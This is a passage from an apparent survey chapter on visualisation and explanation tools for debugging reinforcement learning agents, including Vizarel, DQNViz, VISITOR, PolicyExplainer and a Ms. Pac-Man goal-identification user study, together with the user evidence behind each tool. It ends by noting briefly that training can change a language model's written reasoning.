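Deshpande and Schneider presented an early prototype of Vizarel in 2020. Later that year, *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) described a fuller version. The developer loads a saved copy of an agent, lets it act for some episodes and chooses which charts to open.

Some of the charts plot the agent's observations, actions and rewards at each time step. If the agent gives a probability for each action, a histogram can show how these probabilities change. If the reward has several parts, each can have its own line. These lines resemble reward bars, but they show received rewards rather than predicted ones.

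Another chart maps the replay buffer, a store of past steps that many agents learn from. Each step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Vizarel compresses each step to a point on a flat map, so similar steps usually lie close together. Larger points have a larger temporal-difference (TD) error, the same δ that helped to find errors in the CoinRun agent's value estimates, but calculated from Q-values.

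Suppose an agent in cell 7 of the corridor predicts a return of 6 for moving right, then moves right and collects the treasure worth 10. The episode then ends, so there is no next value to add, and the TD error is 10 − 6 = 4.

The map is linked to the other charts:

| What the developer does | What Vizarel shows |
|---|---|
| Points at a step | A picture of the environment at that moment |
| Draws a loop around a group of steps | How the actions or rewards in the group are distributed |
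| Selects a few steps to compare | Which parts of the state or action differ most |
| Selects a step to see its episode | The TD error over the whole episode |

Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider walk through an example in which an agent trained with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agent's TD errors vary widely, which they take as a sign that the critic overestimates values, and they suggest an algorithm that reduces overestimation. The developer can also point at the peaks on an episode's error chart to see the matching movements, then draw a loop around similar steps on the map. If these steps have very different actions or rewards, methods that reduce the variation might help. The developer then changes the training and runs it again.

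The walkthrough is weaker evidence than a user test because the people who built Vizarel chose the example and knew where to look. They also don't report retraining the agent to confirm the diagnosis. Large TD errors can have other causes, such as random rewards or rarely visited states. To check for overestimation, a developer could compare the critic's predictions with the rewards the agent went on to collect.

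### A small prediction error can go with a bad policy

Vizarel's map draws attention to large errors, so a developer may assume that an agent with small errors is fine. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, give examples where this is wrong. They trained four versions of an actor-critic agent to steady a spacecraft that has captured a piece of debris. In all four, the turning force stayed near its limit and the spacecraft went out of control:

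| Version | TD error during training |
|---|---|
| Basic | Rises, falls slowly, then swings around 1.3 |
| With a slowly changing copy of the critic to set its targets | Smoother, but still high |
| Also with scaled costs, less weight on extreme errors and smoothed actions | Falls to a low level |
| The same without smoothed actions | Falls to a low level |

The researchers divided the costs that the last two versions learned from by 10, which by itself makes the errors smaller. But the errors also fell during each of these two runs, and the agents still failed.

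The TD error measures how well the critic's predictions fit each other and the rewards the agent receives, but not whether the agent could have done better. Jueng's pit agent, for example, could predict its own return correctly and still miss a higher one.

To look for the cause of the failures, Liu and colleagues drew loss landscapes. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and a landscape shows how it would change if the network had different weights. Nobody can draw thousands of weights at once, so they used two directions, d₁ and d₂, in which the weights had moved most during training:

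height at (α, β) = L(w + α d₁ + β d₂)

Here w is a reference set of weights and L is the loss. There is one landscape for the critic and one for the actor, with the final critic kept fixed for the actor's landscape. Two more charts show how the TD error relates to changes in the actor's weights and to the spacecraft's state.

In all four versions, the actor's landscape was much steeper in one direction than in the other, even when the critic's had become smoother. Liu and colleagues conclude that this steepness drove the actor towards the maximum turning force, where it had no force left for corrections. Their explanation is plausible, but without a successful agent for comparison, we can't tell whether a good actor's landscape would look different. They suggest penalising forces near the limit but don't report testing this.

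Reward charts can also mislead, because reward may seem to rise while the agent is getting worse, as Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024) warn in *RLInspect*. Their tool therefore also charts the states the agent has visited, how sure it is of its actions, and the gradients used to adjust its weights. In their demonstration, an agent balancing a pole on a cart became less sure of its actions from about episode 650, and its rewards became more erratic. They attribute this to gradients that fell almost to zero, but that happened in episodes 666 to 672, after the agent's confidence had begun to drop. Charts on a shared time axis help designers check the order of events in this way.

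### DQNViz and searches for patterns

Wang, Gou and colleagues (2019) used DQNViz, a visual tool, to find a problem in training and then measured whether their solution worked. The tool shows the training of a DQN agent in Breakout at four levels of detail, from overall statistics to short stretches of play.

The tool writes the agent's actions as a string of digits: 0 for staying still, 1 for firing the ball, 2 for moving right and 3 for moving left. It does the same for rewards, which are 1, 4 or 7 points depending on the row of bricks, and 0 when the ball hits none. A developer can search 25,000 steps for a pattern and replay the matching moments:

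| Search | What it finds |
|---|---|
| `3{30,}` in the actions | At least 30 moves to the left in a row |
| `(20*30*){5,}` in the actions | A step right and a step left, with or without pauses, at least five times in a row |
| `(70+){5,}` in the rewards | At least five hits in a row on the top two rows |

Wang and colleagues found that the agent sometimes hesitated between left and right, or kept repeating the same trip between the left edge and the middle of the screen. DQN takes some random actions during training, and one of these could end such a loop. At other times, a random action spoiled a deliberate move and cost the agent a life. The researchers therefore wrote a program that uses these patterns to decide when the agent should act at random. They compared it with two fixed rates of random action, averaging over ten runs of 25,000 steps:

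| Random actions | Total reward | Games played | Random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 5% | 4,198.6 | 16.6 | 1,269.4 |
| Fixed rate of 2% | 3,780.8 | 9.9 | 492.1 |
| Chosen by pattern | 4,899.2 | 11.4 | 503 |

The pattern program earned about 30% more than the 2% rate with nearly the same number of random steps, so the timing of those steps apparently mattered. At 2%, the agent played the fewest games, so it survived longest in each. But it earned the least, possibly because it spent many steps in loops.

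This is good evidence for the change to the training, but it doesn't show that other developers would find such problems with DQNViz. The method is also hard to use elsewhere. Saldanha (2019), in *ReLVis*, notes that DQNViz works with only one environment, which has a few discrete actions. HalfCheetah's actions vary continuously, so a developer would have to group them before writing them as a short list of digits.

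### A shared map for several agents

VISITOR, the interface that Metz and colleagues built after their interviews, works with many environments and algorithms. It places every recorded state on a flat map and connects successive states with lines. Several agents, or several stages of one agent's training, can share a map. The user can colour the map by action, reward or value estimate. One view merges similar states, so agents that behave alike follow the same line until their behaviour diverges.

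A linked chart shows reward over time. It can also compare the agent's value estimates with the rewards it later collected, which is the check needed in the HalfCheetah walkthrough.

Eight experts in machine learning tried VISITOR on Atari agents, though not all of them did every task:

| Game | What the experts had to find | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Important events, such as the ball breaking through the wall | 8 of 8 |
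| Breakout | Balls that the paddle narrowly missed | 6 of 8 |
| Breakout | That always taking the most probable action would prevent some misses | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest | That the agent had to learn to refill its oxygen | 4 of 5 |
| Seaquest | That it had to collect divers before it could refill | 2 of 5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | That the reward stopped growing, and why | 6 of 6 |

These results are more informative than ratings because the researchers could check the answers. However, no group worked with plain videos and ordinary reward charts, which might have been enough to produce many of the findings. A study leader also suggested functions to use during the tasks.

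The experts relied heavily on the reward chart and the pictures of the game. They often found the map hard to interpret, and the researchers had to encourage them to use it. In Seaquest, two experts used the map to find the refilling behaviour. They worked out that height on the map roughly matched the submarine's height on the screen. The axes of such maps generally have no fixed meaning, however.

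Metz and colleagues later added more views and clearer labels. The average rating for comparing agents was 4.4 out of 7 in the first study and 6.0 after these changes, but the second figure comes from only two new participants.

### Questions and answers for people new to the field

PolicyExplainer, the interface presented in *Why?*, is meant for people without training in reinforcement learning. Saulières contrasts it with DQNViz, DRLViz and other interfaces that help experts debug agents. Its designers first consulted three researchers with at least four years' experience in the field, who wanted an overview of the states and expected rewards, a readable view of each state, and a way to question the agent's choices. Users can also choose which explanations to open, which is meant to avoid the kind of overload that people experienced with bars and maps in the strategy game.

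The interface has eight linked panels. One lists the states in order of how much the choice of action matters, which it calculates as

C(s) = max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a)

HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the lowest Q-value instead, which can change the ranking. In the invented Ms. Pac-Man example, HIGHLIGHTS gives 290 for the moment with the ghost and 230 for the moment with the power pill. PolicyExplainer's formula reverses the order, with 80 for the ghost and 145 for the power pill, because one terrible action alongside three good ones lowers the average less than it lowers the minimum. A designer looking for dangers might therefore prefer the HIGHLIGHTS formula.

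PolicyExplainer answers questions using a decision tree trained to imitate the policy. For "Why this action?", it shows the conditions in the tree that led to the action. For "Why not that one?", it finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action and shows the conditions for both. For "When?", it shows the three sets of conditions that cover the most states. In the examples, the tree matched the policy in at least 99% of states.

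One example is a robot that can carry two boxes but always delivers one before picking up the next. A user who asks why the robot did not pick up a second box learns that it picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. This answer describes the habit exactly, but a designer would still need to find out why training produced it.

Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer's visual explanations with written ones from an earlier method. They rated the visual explanations as significantly easier to understand and process and said these increased their trust more, and all ten preferred them. The students took 40 to 59 seconds on average to understand a visual explanation, but the times for text are unreliable because some students gave up on some of the written explanations. More importantly, the students decided for themselves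 when they had understood, and nobody checked whether they were right. Three HIV researchers also liked the interface after using it with an agent that recommends treatments, but one wanted to see confidence values instead of Q-values.

### An agent without a map

An agent that defends a computer network has no position to show from above. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents an interface for such agents in a simulated company network, where a "blue" agent defends the computers against a "red" one. After training, the user can see the reward for each episode, the sequence of the blue agent's actions and a pie chart of how often it took each one. The pie chart can show when the agent repeats a single action, and the sequence also shows loops of several actions.

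For any step, the interface draws two diagrams of the network, one as the blue agent perceives it and one as it really is. Suppose the agent ignores an infected computer. If the first diagram shows the computer as clean, the agent lacked the information it needed. If both diagrams show the infection, the designer should look at what the agent has learned to do. Comparing the diagrams avoids a common problem with overhead views, where the designer sees things the agent can't.

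Tholl and colleagues describe how to use CybORGView but report no test with users. The tool works only after training has finished, supports two learning algorithms in one environment, and doesn't show what happens inside the agent.

### Choosing rewards with a score and a plot

The evidence for these tools is very uneven:

| Tool | People who tried it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vizarel | None reported | A walkthrough by its creators |
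| Loss landscapes | None reported | An analysis of four failed agents |
| DQNViz | Deep learning experts | Case studies, and a training change measured over ten runs |
| VISITOR | Eight experts | Findings that the researchers could check, and ratings |
| PolicyExplainer | Ten students and three HIV researchers | Ratings, times and opinions |
| CybORGView | None reported | A description of how to use it |

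None of these studies compared how often people were right with and without the tool. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, with 11 people who had all done reinforcement learning research. The participants had to choose the reward function that better matched what an expert on the task wanted.

The researchers developed a score for this match, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. An expert ranks several trajectories from best to worst, and a program ranks the same ones by the return that the reward function and discount factor give them. The score compares the two rankings, pair by pair:

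score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the program's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car:

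| Outcome | Average return | Rank by return | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe trip with a 10% risk of crashing | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Five of the six pairs agree and one does not, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If the designer changes the return for a crash to −100, the risky trip's expected return becomes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The trip then ranks below staying parked, and the score rises to 1.

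The designer can calculate this score before training an agent. The score could also reveal a bad discount factor. In the corridor, a person would rank the path to the large treasure above the path to the small one, but a discount factor of 0.3 reverses this order, giving a score of −1.

Harmless shaping rewards do not affect the score. Potential-based shaping gives each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step. Over an endless trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. The returns of trajectories that start in the same state therefore shift by the same amount and keep their order.

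In the experiment, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. This makes rewards harder to judge than they look, since a reward for not being thirsty might lead the agent to stay by the water. In one pair of reward functions, the first led to an average of 49.7 out of 200 steps without hunger, and the second to 1.6.

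Participants saw 12 ranked trajectories with video clips. They then made four choices between two reward functions in each of three conditions. In one, they had only the functions and the ranked clips. In another, they also had the score for each function. In the last, they also had a plot with the expert's ranking and each function's ranking side by side, and lines that linked the same trajectories. The researchers had trained agents with three learning algorithms on every function, so they knew which choices were correct:

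| What people had | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 |
| With the score | 93% | 1.96 | 334 |
| With the score and the plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 |

Participants made significantly more correct choices and had a lower workload in both conditions with the score than with the functions alone. The differences in time were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the score, six of the 11 practitioners did no better than guessing, so field experience was not enough to judge a reward function by reading it.

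Adding the plot raised accuracy only from 93% to 95%, a difference of about one choice out of the 44 in each condition. But 73% of participants liked the version with the plot best, and one said it showed exactly which trajectories the function ranked differently from the expert. Three people who had made no mistakes with the functions alone took longer when they had the score and the plot.

The test also favoured the score because the "expert" ranking came from the number of steps without hunger, the same measure the researchers used to decide which choices were correct. A real expert may rank trajectories inconsistently or overlook something important, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that the score could then mislead the designer. The times also don't include ranking the trajectories. Twelve trajectories were a reasonable number here, as scores based on 12 had an average correlation of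 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, but more complex tasks may need more.

The participants chose between finished reward functions and did not have to write or repair one. The plot might be more useful for repairs, because a designer who knows a score is 0.67 still has to find which trajectories are in the wrong order.

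## Four explanations of Ms. Pac-Man agents, tested by asking for the goal

Different kinds of view are hard to compare using ratings and case studies. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared four kinds of explanation on a task with a right answer. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards, then showed 100 people game screens with explanations and asked which goal the agent had. In this task, which they call goal identification, people have to work out what an agent is working towards over a whole game, whereas in many earlier studies they only had to predict its next action.

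### Four goals and 20 screens

The maze in Ms. Pac-Man contains dots and four energy pills, also called power pills. When Ms. Pac-Man eats an energy pill, the ghosts turn blue for a while and she can eat them. The four agents earned these rewards:

| Goal | Reward | How often it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 1 for each dot | Every 2 or 3 steps |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 1 for each energy pill or blue ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps |
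| Survive | 0.5 for each step alive | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive | Every step |

Towers and colleagues included the last goal because it makes no sense to a human player. Designers often have to explain agents whose behaviour looks irrational, so an explanation should work for these agents too.

Towers's doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025), gives a fuller account of the experiment. A program chose 20 screens, five from each agent's games. Like HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, it favoured moments that differed from those already chosen and in which the choice of action mattered. The researchers then explained what each of the four agents would do on every screen, so each screen appeared equally often with each goal. The screen itself therefore gave no clue to the answer, and anyone who ignored the explanations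 would be right 25% of the time on average.

Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation. This produced 400 answers per kind, or about 100 for each combination of explanation and goal. People never learned whether their answers were right.

### A clip from a similar situation

One explanation was a video of what the agent did in a similar situation in the past. The program keeps a record of the agent's observations and actions. To explain a new observation ô, it finds the recorded observation o_i with the smallest distance

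‖E(o_i) − E(ô)‖

and plays the steps that followed it. E is a small network that compresses an observation into a short list of numbers, 16 in this experiment. It works from the activations in the agent's own network, so two screens count as similar if the agent's network represents them in a similar way, even if their pixels differ.

In an earlier survey, Towers showed two five-second clips of 50 steps each, because the same situation can lead to different outcomes by chance. To keep the clips from overlapping, the program skips any step close to one it has already used.

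The method works on a finished agent without retraining it. But it always returns the closest match in the record, even if that isn't very close, and the clip alone doesn't show how close the match is.

### Rewards predicted for each of the next 40 steps

A Q-value combines all future rewards in one number. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split it by time step:

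Q(s, a) = E[r_t] + E[γ r_{t+1}] + … + E[γ^{N−1} r_{t+N−1}] + E[γ^N r_{t+N} + γ^{N+1} r_{t+N+1} + …]

Here E is the average over what may happen after the agent takes action a in state s. The network outputs each of the first N terms separately and sums all later terms into one final term. The split is exact because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This method is called temporal reward decomposition.

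They give the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, one per step, or up to a treasure worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the terms are:

| Direction | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The two Q-values are close, but the terms show one path with steady small rewards and another with a single large one. Nobody can recover these terms from the Q-value, so the network has to learn them. The target for the first term is the reward the agent receives. The target for each later term is γ times the next step's prediction of the term before it, because a reward due in five steps should be due in four once the agent has moved.

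Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents in this way. In one run, retraining did not lower the Ms. Pac-Man agent's score, which was 2,756 compared with 2,433 for the original. But a designer would be examining a slightly different agent, which might not have the same fault as the original.

The charts can show regular timing in the predicted rewards that the total does not show. In one Space Invaders example, the agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps. Because each reward in that example is 0 or 1, the height of a peak is also the predicted probability of a reward at that step. Peaks were narrow for near rewards and spread over several steps for distant ones, as one would expect when the timing is uncertain.

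A designer can also subtract one action's chart from another's. In Seaquest, the difference between firing and doing nothing was an early peak and a later one in the opposite direction, after which the two predictions matched. Waiting therefore only delayed the reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) presents a similar method that can split predictions by reward type as well as by time, which would combine these charts with reward bars.

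The survey showed the chart for the next 40 steps with a written summary, because Towers expected people without technical training to struggle with the chart alone. GPT-4o, a language model, writes these summaries, and some of Towers's examples show that they can be wrong. On one Breakout chart, the highest peak was 0.27, a 27% chance of breaking a brick. When the prompt explained the game, the model wrote that the agent would probably break one "with a high level of confidence". Without that explanation, it reported the 0.27.

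### A saliency map for one action, and a sentence

The saliency maps came from SARFA, which Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed to explain one chosen action. Like plain perturbation, it changes part of the input, but it measures whether the chosen action loses its advantage over the others:

1. Convert the Q-values into shares that add up to 1. The chosen action â has the share P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a).
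2. Measure how far this share falls after the change: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).
3. Leave out the chosen action and measure how much the shares of the other actions change relative to each other. This is the KL divergence D, and K = 1 / (1 + D) is close to 1 when they barely change.
4. Combine the two: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either K or Δp is low.

Here is an invented example for an agent that is about to go left. The column for plain perturbation contains half the squared change in the Q-values, added up over the actions:

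| What the program covers | Left | Up | Right | Plain perturbation | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Distant energy pill | 1 | 0 | −1 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Ghost on the right | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.36 |
| Dots on the left | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.62 |

The energy pill ranks highest under plain perturbation but doesn't affect the choice, like the displayed score in the earlier Pong example, and SARFA gives it a score of 0. SARFA also ranks the dots above the ghost, because covering the ghost changes the value of "right" but not of "left". A designer might still consider the ghost a good reason to go left, so SARFA can understate an agent's reasons for rejecting an alternative.

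The last explanation was a single sentence naming the agent's next action, such as moving left. Towers included it as a baseline, to see how well people could work out a goal from one action.

### How often people found the goal

The clips were by far the most successful. The table shows the overall accuracy, followed by the number of correct answers out of about 100 for each goal:

| Explanation | Overall | Eat dots | Energy pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
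|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar situation | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |

Of the 100 people, 44 got at least three of their four questions right with clips, compared with 9 with predicted rewards, 8 with the next action and 5 with SARFA maps. About 5 would have done so if everyone had guessed.

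Even with the clips, participants often confused goals that produce similar behaviour. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, 46 answers named energy pills and ghosts, more than the 41 that were correct. An agent that clears a corridor of dots will also run into energy pills. When the goal was to lose a life, 28 answers named energy pills and ghosts, since an agent heading for a ghost could be trying to eat it or to be eaten. One participant asked about an agent that died, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?" A designer watching a short clip may also be unable to tell a strange goal from poor play.

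The relatively good result for the next action and survival is partly due to people's habit of choosing "survive". They chose it in 144 of their 400 answers to these questions, or 36%, whatever the real goal was. Even if they had ignored the sentence, this habit would have produced about 36 correct answers, not far below the 46 they got. The sentences also often contained too little information to identify the goal, because agents with different goals had the same best action on nine of the 20 screens.

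### Why negative rewards gave one goal away

The predicted rewards helped mainly with one goal, "lose a life". It was the only goal with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed that the predictions were below zero could identify it without understanding the rest of the chart. People shown this explanation chose "lose a life" only 75 times, and 51 of those answers were correct. Accuracy across the other three goals was about 30%.

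In principle, the charts could also distinguish those goals. Survival should produce a steady reward at every step, dots a reward every few steps, and energy pills and ghosts an occasional peak. But people had to connect these patterns with the reward functions, and many found this hard. When the goal was survival, they chose "eat dots" 42 times and the correct answer only 27 times.

This should be easier for a designer, who wrote the reward function and knows what pattern to expect. For the same reason, a designer would learn nothing new from the sign of the rewards. The chart would be more useful for finding a prediction that doesn't fit that pattern, such as no expected reward just before the agent eats a dot.

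### Why the saliency maps suggested the wrong goals

With SARFA maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals:

| Real goal | Most popular answer | Times chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | Energy pills and ghosts | 30 | 27 |
| Energy pills and ghosts | Survive | 33 | 21 |
| Survive | Energy pills and ghosts | 33 | 27 |
| Lose a life | Eat dots | 37 | 16 |

Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between people and networks. A viewer imagines which objects would matter to an agent with a given goal, then looks for the goal that fits the map. This works only if the network relies on the same objects. Otherwise, many viewers will make the same mistake, because they share the same expectations.

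A bright ghost, like the bright paddles in Pong, has several possible explanations. The agent could be running away from it, hunting it or trying to be caught. One participant in the goal study could not tell whether the bright areas were places to escape to or things to collect.

If people were only guessing, the most popular answer would be wrong for all four agents about a third of the time, so the four wrong favourites are weak evidence of consistent mistakes. When 100 people guess among four goals, the most popular answer usually gets about 30 votes, which matches the result for the dot-eating agent. Only the 37 votes for "eat dots" when the agent was trying to lose a life are more than guessing would usually produce. The safest conclusion is that the maps did not help, and that they probably misled people about that agent.

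SARFA had done much better in a different task. Puri and colleagues gave 40 skilled chess players 15 puzzles. The players solved 72.41% of them with SARFA maps, 56.67% with no map and 40.84% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method. But chess players already know the goal and only need to find the pieces that matter for the best move, whereas people in the Ms. Pac-Man survey didn't know the goal.

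### Feeling sure and being right

After each kind of explanation, people rated it from 1 to 5 for how confident they had been, how easy it was to identify the goal and how well the explanation had helped them understand it. The average ratings were a poor guide to accuracy:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
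| Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |

People felt they understood the agent almost as well from seeing its next action as from the clips, but they identified its goal correctly only about half as often. They gave predicted rewards the lowest ratings, although their answers with that explanation were the second most accurate. The 32 people who said they had understood little or nothing from the predicted rewards got 42% of those questions right, while the 34 who said they had mostly understood got 31%.

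People also rated their confidence in each answer. With clips, "very confident" answers were correct more often than "unconfident" ones (60% against 31%). With the next action, people were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of these were correct. Across all 16 questions, the correlation between a person's average confidence and accuracy was 0.159, so confidence accounted for less than 3% of the variation in accuracy.

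Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, found a similar gap in a study of 81 people. They asked participants which objects mattered most to three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. A control group saw five selected screens for each agent, with the action the agent took in each. Two other groups also saw altered screens meant to show what would have changed the action. One group's altered screens came from Olson and colleagues' method, and the other's came from a new method that turns a screen where the agent would take one action into a screen where it would take another. The control group averaged 0.8 out of 3, compared with 1.18 for the group shown the older method and 1.65 for the group shown the new one.

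The people who scored highest were no more satisfied than the control group, and those who saw the older altered screens were significantly less satisfied. Some complained about visual errors in the pictures. The new method's screens led these agents to choose the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, so people learned something useful from explanations that were often wrong in detail. But what they learned did not help them choose the agent that would survive longer or score more points.

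These results also cast doubt on evidence based only on ratings. In Towers's earlier survey, people preferred video explanations to saliency maps in 83.3% of comparisons. Towers now says that such answers measure preference and can't show whether an explanation works.

### What a designer can't learn from this test

The participants came from a recruitment website and were not designers, though 39 of them said they had studied or implemented AI. These 39 got 33.0% of the questions right, compared with 36.2% for the others, so general experience with AI did not help. The result may not apply to people who train reinforcement learning agents and can read a chart of expected rewards. Gyevnar and Towers themselves stress that an explanation for debugging may suit a researcher but not an end user.

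The low score for predicted rewards may be due more to the chart than to the idea of rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found that non-experts could interpret reward functions as well as they could interpret goals. Several participants in the survey by Towers and colleagues wrote that they could not read the charts or follow the instructions, and others found the pictures too small. The survey had no attention checks after the introduction, and the average time per question fell from over 30 seconds at the start to about 15 at the end, though accuracy stayed about the same.

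Each question also covered only one moment, which made the comparison uneven, because a clip contains many successive actions while a SARFA map or a sentence concerns only the next one. A designer could collect maps from hundreds of moments and look for a pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods would compare after an hour's work with one agent.

All four agents learned with DQN and played the same game, and other games might favour other views. The agents sometimes made moves that were poor for their own goals, so some explanations may have described a mistake rather than a strategy. If two agents took the same path for different reasons, as in the corridor with two treasures, a clip of that path could not show the difference, but the predicted rewards might.

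No group saw the plain game view without an explanation. This matters little for a still screen, because the design fixes the expected score at 25%. A plain video of the agent playing on from that screen would have been a much more important comparison. Ms. Pac-Man already shows its maze from above, so the most successful explanation was essentially an overhead view of the agent in motion, with a program choosing the moment. The experiment doesn't show whether finding a similar past situation is any better than letting the agent play for another five seconds. A designer with a simulator can let the agent play on immediately, and may need to search for past situations only when they are hard to recreate, as with a robot in a busy warehouse.

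## Comparing views across kinds of agent

All four agents in the goal identification test learned with DQN, so the researchers could use Q-values from each. Many other agents have no Q-values, and some have no value estimates at all. To compare views across such agents, a researcher needs to know what information each agent can supply and how to score very different displays on the same scale.

### What each kind of agent can supply

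| Kind of agent | What it calculates when it acts | What a designer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based, such as DQN | A Q-value for every action | Separate predictions for each reward type or time step |
| Actor-critic | Action probabilities, and usually one value estimate for the state | Values of the actions it didn't take |
| Policy without a critic | Action probabilities | Any estimate of value |
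| Recurrent | The outputs of one of the designs above, plus a memory | A way to read the memory, such as a probe |
| Planning with a learned model | Predicted rewards and states for the actions it considers | A way to read the predicted states, if they are not pictures |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | A probability for every possible next word or part of a word | An estimate of value, if training used no critic, and a check on any reasoning it writes |

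A designer can record episodes of any kind of agent, or change its environment and watch what happens. With access to the network, the designer can also alter the input and measure how much the output changes.

Other views mean different things for different kinds of agent. HIGHLIGHTS ranks moments by the gap between Q-values, which estimates how much reward a wrong action would lose. For a policy without a critic, a program could use the gap between action probabilities instead, but this measures only how strongly the agent favours one action. For example, an agent may go right 99% of the time in an empty corridor, where a wrong step loses almost no reward.

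Even two value-based agents can produce maps that aren't comparable. Suppose one agent receives ten times as much reward as another for everything. Its Q-values are ten times as large, and it makes the same choices. SARFA, the saliency method in the goal identification test, converts Q-values into shares with an exponential function, so it gives these two agents different scores. In this invented example, covering some dots makes "left" no better than "up":

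| Agent | Q-values for left, up and right | After covering the dots | Fall in the share of "left" | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rewards | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Rewards times ten | 30, 20, 10 | 20, 20, 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The dots matter equally to both choices, but they look much brighter on the second agent's map. A designer should therefore put the Q-values on a common scale before comparing the brightness of two maps.

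### Language models and the updates that train them

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, it writes several responses to a prompt, and a program or another model gives each response a reward. The training algorithm then makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. The finished text is equivalent to the overhead view, because it shows what the model did but not why.

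Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *UNIPO*, present a web tool that displays this training. It covers five algorithms, including PPO, which trains a critic as a second model, and GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO compares the responses to the same prompt with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If three of four responses receive a reward of 1 and the other receives 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are correct, every advantage is 0.

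UNIPO has three linked views. One draws measures such as reward and response length as rings, with training steps running round the circle. When the user selects a step, another view shows the responses, with tokens in green if the update will make them more likely and pink if it will make them less likely. Clicking on a token opens the algorithm's formula with that token's numbers filled in. These include the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated the response.

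In one example, the prompt asks for the larger of two numbers that differ by 3 and add up to 31. Every response in the group correctly answers 17 and earns a reward of 1. But the tokens are white because the advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from this prompt. A designer who saw only the reward chart might take the high reward to mean that the prompt was useful. DAPO, another of the five algorithms, skips groups whose responses are all right or all wrong.

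The colours show what training will reinforce, not what caused the model to choose a word. In GRPO's usual form, all the tokens in a response share one advantage, so the display can't pick out the reasoning step that made the answer correct. Cho and colleagues built their examples from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems. They describe how a hypothetical teacher and a hypothetical researcher would use UNIPO, but report no test with real users.

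Designers also want to know which habits training is strengthening. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common. Its measurements cover training as a whole, so they could complement a display of single tokens.

### When training changes the reasoning a designer reads

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the designer can read it as a view of the agent. This view is imperfect because training can change what the model writes without improving what it does.

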